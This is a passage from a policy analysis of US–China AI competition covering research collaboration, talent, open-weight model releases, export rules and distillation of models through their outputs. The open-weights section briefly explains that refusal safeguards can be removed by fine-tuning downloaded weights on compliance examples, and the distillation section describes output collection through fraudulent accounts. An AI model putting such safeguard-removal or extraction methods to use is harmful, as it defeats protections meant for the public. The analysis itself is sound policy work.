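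The drift began long before the chip controls or the China Initiative, the Justice Department programme described below. Gallo and colleagues interpret it as the two countries holding back, but the data could also be explained by China training more AI researchers, which gave them more possible partners at home who spoke their language. Sorting people by institution also hides part of the exchange, since a Beijing graduate at Stanford counts as American. The AI papers stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the chip controls, so the study can't show how either affected collaboration.

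Wagner and Simon wrote *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (2026) for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. The paper describes a sharp decline in American research collaboration with China since 2017, including in many fields with no military use. That decline is easier to connect to American policy because the policies began at about the same time.

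Other countries affect whether China can be isolated. Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had moved towards China and away from the United States, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had moved closer to both. So an American who stops working with Chinese colleagues can still share a co-author with them in Paris or Tokyo.

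### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and ended it in 2022. Matt Olsen, the official who ended it, said the label had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. During the same years the NIH, the largest public funder of American medical research, investigated grant holders for undisclosed foreign ties. Donovan reports that 119 scientists, almost half of those investigated, lost their jobs over undisclosed affiliations, patents or grants.

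Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, estimated the effect on everyone else. They followed the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021, and compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The method, known as difference-in-differences, uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the investigations. If output grew by 6 percent among scientists with partners elsewhere and by 2 percent among those with Chinese partners, the estimated effect would be a loss of four points. (Those two figures are only an illustration.)

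Jia and colleagues found that scientists with Chinese partners became less productive after the investigations began, and that the fall was larger when influential papers were given more weight. It was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had collaborated more with China. Since the investigations reached only a few hundred people, most of the loss must have come from scientists who had not been accused of anything. The main weakness is that the pandemic began two years into the period and may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. The study also covers medical science, where laboratories share samples and patients, so it may overstate what would happen in AI.

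Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, used the Scopus database of scientific papers to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before 2018. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of these researchers' papers and of their co-authors fell. The declines were largest for the most productive researchers and for those working on subjects that Americans dominated.

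Supporters of restrictions can cite the Chinese study as good evidence that cutting ties slowed some of China's best scientists. Opponents can say that it slowed American scientists too. The investigations were meant to prevent theft, but neither study measured how much they prevented. The two studies also measured the slowdowns in different units, so their results can't be compared to show which country's scientists were slowed more.

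In AI, the effect on China is probably smaller now than it was in 2018. The effect was largest in subjects that Americans dominated, and China now receives a larger share of citations to AI papers than the United States does.

### Who works where

American AI depends heavily on people who grew up in China. The think tank MacroPolo used authorship of papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference as a proxy for being a top AI researcher, and classified the authors by the country of their first degree. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had first degrees from China and 37 percent from the United States. A first degree roughly indicates where someone grew up, but not their citizenship, so the 38 percent includes many Americans.

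Most of these people stay. The figure from the first section, 87 of 100 still at American institutions after six years, amounts to a loss of about 2.3 percent a year. If that rate doubled, about 75 would remain after six years. The figure is reassuring because those years included the China Initiative and the pandemic, but it covers established researchers and doesn't measure how many talented 22-year-olds in Beijing have decided not to come.

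China also needs scientists with foreign experience less than it did. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers in the Hoover Institution's study had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned home. Leading Chinese laboratories still pay much less than American ones, and scientists who give up the higher salary have usually been offered something other than money or have had trouble staying in the United States.

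Donovan thinks more researchers now have trouble staying in the United States. Among those who recently left because of green card refusals, lost funding or layoffs, he names Kai Chen, a developer of ChatGPT who moved to Canada, and Yi Shouliang, a carbon capture expert who moved to China. The Nobel laureate Ardem Patapoutian received an offer of 20 years of funding in any Chinese city he liked after the NIH cut his grant. Donovan also cites surveys in which as many as three-quarters of scientists were looking for work abroad. Far more people say in surveys that they are looking than actually leave, as the 87 of 100 suggests.

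### Spies, secrets and lost talent

Critics of scrutiny sometimes understate the case for it. Under a policy of military-civilian fusion, China tries to remove the barriers between its civilian research and its armed forces, so an ordinary university partner there may pass what it learns to the military. Some Chinese contracts have encouraged researchers to hide their ties on American grant applications. Donovan accepts this and thinks it demands a national response. Insiders have also stolen company secrets. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A shortage of public cases is weak evidence that such theft is rare, since agencies and companies have reasons to keep their losses quiet.

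Ding took files from a company, however, so checks on university grants would not have stopped him. Better control over who can copy which files might have. Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, the main American policy on research security, agencies examine applicants' foreign ties and can refuse to fund them. Donovan also argues that this protects the government's money but doesn't protect ideas from foreign governments, because a refused applicant still has the idea, now knows that officials objected to the affiliation and not to the science, and has every reason to look for money elsewhere. He compares this with the case of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist whom the United States deported in the 1950s and who then built China's missile programme.

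Security is also expensive. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, estimated that a research programme spending $1 million to $3 million a year might need about as much again for controlled buildings and compliance staff. It based the estimate on figures from the University of Oklahoma. At that rate, a budget that covers ten such programmes without controls would cover about five with them.

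Donovan also worries that Americans will stop knowing what is happening in Chinese laboratories. He argues that trained spies rarely understand enough science to pass as researchers, so visits and joint projects are one of the better ways to avoid surprises. The Corson panel had said something similar about Soviet science. The argument is currently weaker for AI than for fusion or space research, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and methods, and an engineer in Seattle can study them without travelling. The argument will become stronger if Beijing adopts its proposed licences.

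### Visas, funding and the guidelines proposed in 2026

American policy since 2025 has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States, though not consistently. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. But in August President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. The fee is not specific to China, but it makes keeping Chinese graduates in the country more expensive.

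The administration has also cut research funding and has tried to cap what universities can claim for overheads, which help pay for security staff. According to Donovan, university officials say the Energy Department and others now treat almost all basic research as sensitive. The SAFE Research Act, proposed in Congress, would keep federal money out of research involving adversary nations. Donovan points out that large international projects can involve thousands of scientists from dozens of countries, and a Chinese institute could then force the Americans out of one by joining it.

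Wagner and Simon object that officials punish some collaborations but never say which ones are safe, so universities avoid nearly all of them. Wagner and Simon propose that scientific societies sort every field into three groups by the kind of harm a collaboration could do, how likely that is and how bad it would be. A field is green, and fully open, if all three are low. It is yellow if one is elevated, and red if two are high or if the worst outcome would be catastrophic. Researchers in yellow fields would register their projects, listing the partner and the general subject but no confidential details, and nobody could use the register for enforcement.

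Expert panels would decide the details and review them every year. The authors present the list as a starting point and say they compiled it with help from Anthropic's Claude.

Their list provisionally marks artificial intelligence red, meaning classified or restricted to Americans, along with six other fields that they think need finer division. They suggest that theoretical machine learning and language processing might later become yellow or green, that computer vision would be yellow, and that autonomous weapons would stay red. This division fits Washington's present fear badly, because the models that find flaws in software are language models, and language processing is one of the areas that might be restricted least.

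Wagner and Simon define yellow status as collaboration with allies only, but they also want Americans to seek out Chinese scientists in fields where China leads, through a petition if necessary. They haven't settled which countries count as allies. In AI, their list would immediately close work that is open today. A Stanford group and a Tsinghua group currently need no licence to publish a theorem about training together, but under the provisional red label they would have to stop until a panel had reclassified their subject.

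## Releasing model weights to everyone

An engineer in Hangzhou who reads an American paper about a training method still has to write the code, collect the data and find the computing power to use it. If the company behind the paper also publishes its model's weights, the engineer can run that model within days. The weights contain most of what the training achieved, though they don't show how the company trained the model.

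### What a download allows

People usually adapt a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on examples of a particular task. This takes far less computing power than the original training because the model can already read, write and reason.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals, and anyone with the weights can train it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. In the interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls this relatively easy. He expects the danger to grow once anyone can download a model that hacks as well as Anthropic's Mythos.

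A company that sells access to a model can watch for dangerous use and close accounts. Once it releases the weights, it cannot take them back, and the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), pointed out that it cannot monitor what people do with them on their own machines. Even the 25 companies and organisations that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions", accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

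Running a released model still takes chips. Meta's Llama 2 13B has 13 billion parameters, or about 13 gigabytes at one byte each, so it fits on a good desktop computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion, and McGuire notes that it needs a data centre with advanced chips, almost all of which are American. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang (2026), for *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that publishing such large models changes little, because few people could run them on a scale that threatened China, and the United States, which could, has better models. This is only partly reassuring, since a criminal group may need just one copy running on rented chips.

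### The case against American release

ChatBIT is the best-documented case of Chinese military researchers using an American open model. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers described building it from Meta's Llama 2 13B to gather and process intelligence. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (Reuters, in the Taipei Times, 2024). Llama's licence prohibited military use (SiliconANGLE, *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use*, 2024). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that Meta called the use unauthorised, but by then the company could do nothing about it.

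It is unclear how much the PLA gained. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT performed about 90 percent as well as GPT-4, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* points out that they gave no details of the test and didn't say whether anyone used the system in the field. The researchers could also have used Qwen-14B, an open model of about the same size that Alibaba had released nine months before the paper.

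American openness may have contributed to that alternative. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama. Withholding Llama in 2023 might therefore have slowed Chinese developers more than withholding a similar model would today.

More recent evidence of military use mostly concerns Chinese models. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used a mix of foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of the PLA's purchasing documents and finds that the PLA buys models that Chinese companies trained on American chips or distilled from American models. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also finds the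 PLA using Chinese models trained on American chips, but the two findings are not independent because the observatory is part of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. These findings support restrictions on chips and distillation more directly than limits on American open weights.

The stronger objection to publishing a new American model is that it would hand over the result of very expensive training. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk, the Chinese models that took the most computing to train used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If an American company published a model trained with 10^26 operations, Chinese laboratories would get a model trained with about five times as much computing as any of their own. It would make little sense for Washington to deny them the chips for such training and then let them download the result. They could also train the model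 further or use it to generate as many training examples as their chips allowed, and no company could stop them by closing their accounts.

The developer would lose money too, because other companies could sell access to its model without having paid for the training. CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argues that free Chinese models threaten the revenue that is supposed to repay the roughly $700 billion American companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year. A free American frontier model would threaten the same revenue.

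### The case for release

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. People who want a strong model without safeguards can therefore get one regardless of what American companies do. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so the rest of the world doesn't have to rely on Chinese ones.

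The signers of Nvidia's letter also argue that open models help security. They say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers can look for flaws in an open model. This is a good argument for releasing models no stronger than those attackers already have, but it is weaker for a new frontier model, because attackers would get it on the same day as defenders. The Firefox developers benefited from Mythos partly because Anthropic had given it to them and not to everyone.

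Commercial interests affect both sides of this debate. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed ones, did not sign the letter. According to Froman and McGuire's interview, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

Supporters of release also worry about Chinese influence. Countries without a leading laboratory have to build on someone else's model, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes two countries friendly to the United States that have built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it came out in March, received money from the Japanese government and turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects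 countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the release of Chinese model weights with Huawei's expansion in telecoms. In her account, Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products around them and profit from the resulting dependence. But a downloaded model is harder to use as leverage than a telephone network, since Singapore would keep its copy of Qwen if relations with Beijing broke down. It would lose access to the next version, which could matter within a year because the field moves so fast.

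Openness also attracts developers who improve a model and make tools for it. Chinese companies have another reason to release weights that American ones mostly lack. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there don't accept its API (paid online access to a model that stays on the company's servers). *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends that American companies get more government support for open models and incentives to license them permissively.

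### What a release would add to Chinese capability

How much China would gain from an American release depends mainly on the model's age. Suppose an American company had released the weights of one of its models on 20 April 2026, the day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, and the top American score was rising by about 14 points a year.

| American model published that day | Score | Gain over Kimi K2.6 |
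|---|---|---|
| New (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 157.7 | 6.1 points, about five months of progress |
| Five months old (Gemini 3 Pro) | 153.5 | 1.9 points, about a month and a half |
| Best model of six months earlier | below 151.6 | none |
| Typical leading model of a year earlier | about 144 | none; about 8 points worse |

The gain in months is roughly

g = max(0, L − a)

where L is the Chinese lag and a is the age of the American model. With a lag of six months, a new model adds six months to Chinese capability and a six-month-old one adds nothing. If the lag is really eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the six-month-old model adds two. The formula uses China's best model of any kind, because closed Chinese models also contribute to Chinese capability.

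The scores are averages, so an older American model could help with something Chinese models do badly. It could also be the best model of its size, which matters to people who have only a desktop computer. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score is also wider than any of the gains in the table. Still, the example suggests that withholding a year-old model from China achieves very little, while withholding a new one preserves most of the lead.

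A year-old American model that adds nothing to Chinese capability is also unlikely to win many users from better Chinese models, which is a problem for supporters of release. To compete, an American open model would have to be newer, cheaper to run, better in some particular way, or more trusted by customers. Trust may be the most promising of these, because it doesn't help Chinese laboratories build anything.

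### Whose open models people use

Most adoption figures count downloads from the website Hugging Face. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* covers a study of popular new models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* summarises Hugging Face's own report. Other figures count tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, and Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* gives a later figure.

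| What the figure counts | Period | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
| Hugging Face downloads of popular new models | 2025 | 44.2% (2.7 billion) | 27.9% (1.7 billion) | The Decoder |
| Hugging Face downloads, by the site's own report | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | daily.dev |
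| OpenRouter tokens, Chinese open models | late 2025 | nearly 30% | | Takshashila Institution |
| OpenRouter tokens, all Chinese models | August 2026 | close to 60% | | Rogin and Frankel |

All three download counts put China ahead, but by very different margins. The Stanford analysis attributes two-thirds of downloads to neither country, compared with less than a quarter in Hugging Face's report. The analysts probably differed in how they treated models that individuals modify and upload again.

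Downloads also measure use poorly. A test server that fetches a model every morning adds about 30 downloads a month, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. Token counts are closer to use, but OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate China's share of the whole market. They also fluctuate. Rogin and Frankel describe the August figure as almost triple January's, which implies about 20 percent in January, lower than in late 2025.

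Another measure is the number of derivatives, models made by modifying an existing one. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026, and Just Security reported more than 200,000 in August. Neither figure shows how many of them are in use.

Named customers are better evidence that Chinese models are gaining ground in American business. Airbnb and Coinbase use them, and the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a September analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Williams (2026) warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says the best American models could become expensive niche products.

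That hasn't happened so far. OpenAI and Anthropic still earn far more than their Chinese competitors, so customers evidently pay a lot for models that are a few months ahead. But even if shareholders are satisfied, supporters of release worry that American companies could keep most of the revenue while developers in poorer countries learn to build on Qwen.

### American rules

The American government has issued controls on the export of model weights but never enforced them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that officials wanted to keep such models from people who might use them for weapons, cyber attacks or mass surveillance. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis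 & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have exported the weights to most destinations without a licence, but not to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The rule exempted all open-weight models, along with any closed model weaker than the best open one. Officials evidently exempted the weaker closed models because a rival could get something as good anyway. The exemption for open models is harder to justify, because a company would have needed a licence to send its best weights to one customer in Shanghai but could have published them for everyone in China without one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply, and Cheung and Wang write that Washington has found no replacement.

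The debate resumed in 2026, although people disagree about what is being debated. Just Security describes a dispute over whether American developers should be allowed to publish the weights of their most advanced models. McGuire says that nobody in Washington is pushing for a ban on open weights and that officials are worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open. He predicts that within a year American open models will have to pass the same pre-release safety checks as closed ones.

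The White House's plan for testing AI models starts with closed ones. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says officials showed companies the plan on 4 August. Companies would voluntarily submit closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities before release, and open models would be reviewed only if they made a breakthrough. American open models are weaker, which may explain why the plan starts with closed ones. But testing matters more for a strong open model, because a company can repair or withdraw a closed model if testers missed something, and it can't recall weights it has released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release each model.

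Limits on using Chinese models in the United States are a different issue, since they wouldn't keep any knowledge from China. McGuire wants the Commerce Department to stop American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies, stop American cloud providers from hosting their models, and bar anyone, anywhere, from running those models on American chips. He would not punish individuals who download a model. He cites evidence that Chinese models are more likely to write flawed code when their users appear to be American government employees, and argues that nobody can confirm from the weights that fine-tuning has fixed this. That is a serious reason to keep such models out of power stations and government offices, but a weaker reason to ban them from a company's customer service.

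Officials have been more cautious. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July they were considering procurement limits and security warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also examined whether to put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October they had put no Chinese open-model company on the list over distillation. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported that in November they were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. None of these measures would affect which models developers in Jakarta or Lagos choose.

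### Beijing's limits on its own models

The Chinese government has had good reasons to favour open weights. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to models whose weights they have.

But Beijing also worries about losing control of what its laboratories publish. In May, at a round table held by the Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology central to national security. By July, the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

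The export rules the ministry drafted in October resemble the middle level. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk points out that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The top-ten test could cover many more, because a high place on one kind of ranking might be enough. Weights that are already public are exempt, so companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

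China's proposed export controls on AI may turn out to be mild. The Straits Times reports that the ministry has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks that Beijing is showing that it can stop the flow of open models, but isn't stopping it.

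Some companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing an ability should be more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who fine-tunes away the refusals still has a model with the skill, but would have to train a missing skill back in.

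If Beijing stopped the release of its best models, Americans could no longer argue that everyone can download an equally good Chinese model anyway, but they would have a better chance of winning users. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) urged Washington to use that chance to spread American AI as widely as possible, with exceptions for military uses and hostile governments. A company can make those exceptions when it sells access, but not when it publishes weights, so his advice supports selling access to American models abroad more clearly than releasing their weights.

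## Copying a model through its outputs, and theft

A company can sell access to its model without releasing the weights, but customers still receive the model's answers, and some of those customers are competitors. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of collecting enormous numbers of these answers to train their own models.

### What a stronger model's answers teach

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. Quanta Magazine traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. Researchers often ran many models together to get better results, which was cumbersome and expensive, and the three wanted to combine their abilities in a single model. They trained a small model on the probabilities that a large one gave to each possible answer. If the large model gives a photograph a 90 percent chance of showing a dog, 9 percent a wolf and almost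 none a teapot, the small one also learns that dogs look more like wolves than teapots.

Customers of a commercial model see its words but not the full probabilities, so the original distillation method doesn't work through an API, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text that a stronger model wrote.

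Training on a stronger model's outputs saves a lot of trial and error. If a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, it has to write and check about 200 solutions to get one it can learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time needs about two, and a laboratory can buy those. The leading American laboratories have no stronger model to ask, so they have to do the search themselves. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

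A laboratory that is behind can buy more than answers from a leading model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes laboratories using American models to invent practice tasks, write out reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data and grade another model's work. Grading matters because a model in training learns from the grades it receives. Simple arithmetic is easy to grade, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still does everything it should after someone has rewritten it in another programming language.

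A copy doesn't keep all of the original model's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a larger copy scored 72.6 and the smallest scored 28.9. On an easier mathematics test, the smallest copy scored 83.9 percent and R1 scored 97.3. Estimates of how much ability distillation transfers therefore depend heavily on the test.

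### Why a copy rarely overtakes

A model that imitates another learns mainly what the other can already do. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites two explanations for the ban. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

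A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher if its developer adds enough training of its own. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But the added training consists mostly of the student's own attempts at problems, which a laboratory cannot buy from another model, so a shortage of chips still limits it. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes outputs from frontier models as a very good starting point for reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress.

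Followers also lose time. Epoch AI points out that even a laboratory that instantly understood a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the rival kept working.

### What American companies allege

After R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in early 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had hidden their requests behind third-party services.

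In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

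The three cases differ greatly in importance. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who writes Interconnects, considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that the exchanges in the other two cases totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. His institute used 20 billion tokens in one stage of that training for its Olmo 3 model.

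In September, Anthropic made a larger allegation, reporting that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to the Hindustan Times. Alibaba allegedly collected more than 151 million of these, and ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks.

The American government has largely accepted the companies' account. In April, the House Select Committee on China concluded in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) that China extracts abilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud". The four bills recommended in the report's summary all concern chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power, so they would limit distillation only indirectly. A White House memorandum made a similar accusation a week later. Froman and McGuire report that after Kimi K3 came out in July, the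 White House said Moonshot had trained it on illicitly obtained American data and on banned chips in Thailand.

Outsiders can't fully check these claims, because the companies making them hold the records. Those companies also compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic published totals and a description of its methods, but not the records. There is some evidence from other sources. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. The Reuters review of Chinese documents mentioned earlier also supports the accusations. This evidence makes the general practice hard to deny, though it doesn't confirm how many messages any laboratory collected.

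When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that China denies extracting American capabilities. Several Chinese laboratories also dispute that their progress came from distillation. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai interprets American policy as an attempt to keep AI access and competition aligned with American interests.

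The officials are right that distillation is standard, since American companies distil their own models and some sell tools for it. That doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. But breaking a company's terms of service is different from stealing its property, and The Straits Times notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

### The estimate that distillation closes half the gap

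ChinaTalk gives the steps behind the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate mentioned earlier:

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 suggests that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.
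4. The remaining lead is about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lag.

80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The numbers fit a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and

lead ≈ 3.25 × log₂(R)

where R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Four times as many Chinese chips would cut R from 16 to 4, and the lead from 13 months to 6.5.

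The answer depends a good deal on R. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage at about fivefold and expects China to be three to six months behind. Epoch AI uses a ratio of about ten between the leading companies and those with less compute. The next table applies the rule to all three ratios and subtracts the measured lag. The last column includes the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models.

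| American compute advantage | Lead the rule predicts | Left to explain, lag of 6.5 months | Left to explain, lag of 8.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 2.3 months |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1 month | none |

At a ratio of five, compute alone would explain nearly all of the lag, so distillation would have almost no effect. Some of the ratios compare countries and others compare companies. Neither kind shows how much compute each side uses to develop its best model, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

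Even if the ratio is right, subtraction would attribute to distillation the effect of everything else that helps a follower. Chinese engineers read American papers and hire people with American experience. ChinaTalk notes that they can also wait a few months and buy the same training exercises for far less than the first customers paid. It calls the combined advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader, and estimates that it is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Tuning models to public tests would also shrink the measured lag.

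The institute's experimental evidence therefore matters, because it gives the estimate some support besides subtraction. But ChinaTalk calls that evidence scarce, and R1's copies were much smaller than today's frontier models. Epoch AI reached a broadly similar view, that distillation might let a laboratory manage with several times less compute but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI also relied partly on the R1 experiments, however, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. By the rule above, a threefold saving in compute corresponds to about five months and a sixfold saving to about eight and a half.

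Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieve in later training, and doubts that its effect is easy to express in months. Chan, of Brookings, thinks it explains only part of their progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

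CNAS supports action now, but explains why no one can say precisely how much distillation helps Chinese models. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, once with American models' outputs and once without, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues indirectly that Chinese firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't bother with distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost, and the benefit could be small because buying answers is cheap compared with buying chips.

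American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026, which may provide a better test. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by six months, the lag should grow noticeably over the following year. But Washington also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time, and Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed models for that reason. Either measure could therefore explain a growing lag. If the lag stayed at about seven months despite both, the estimate that distillation closes half the gap would look much too high.

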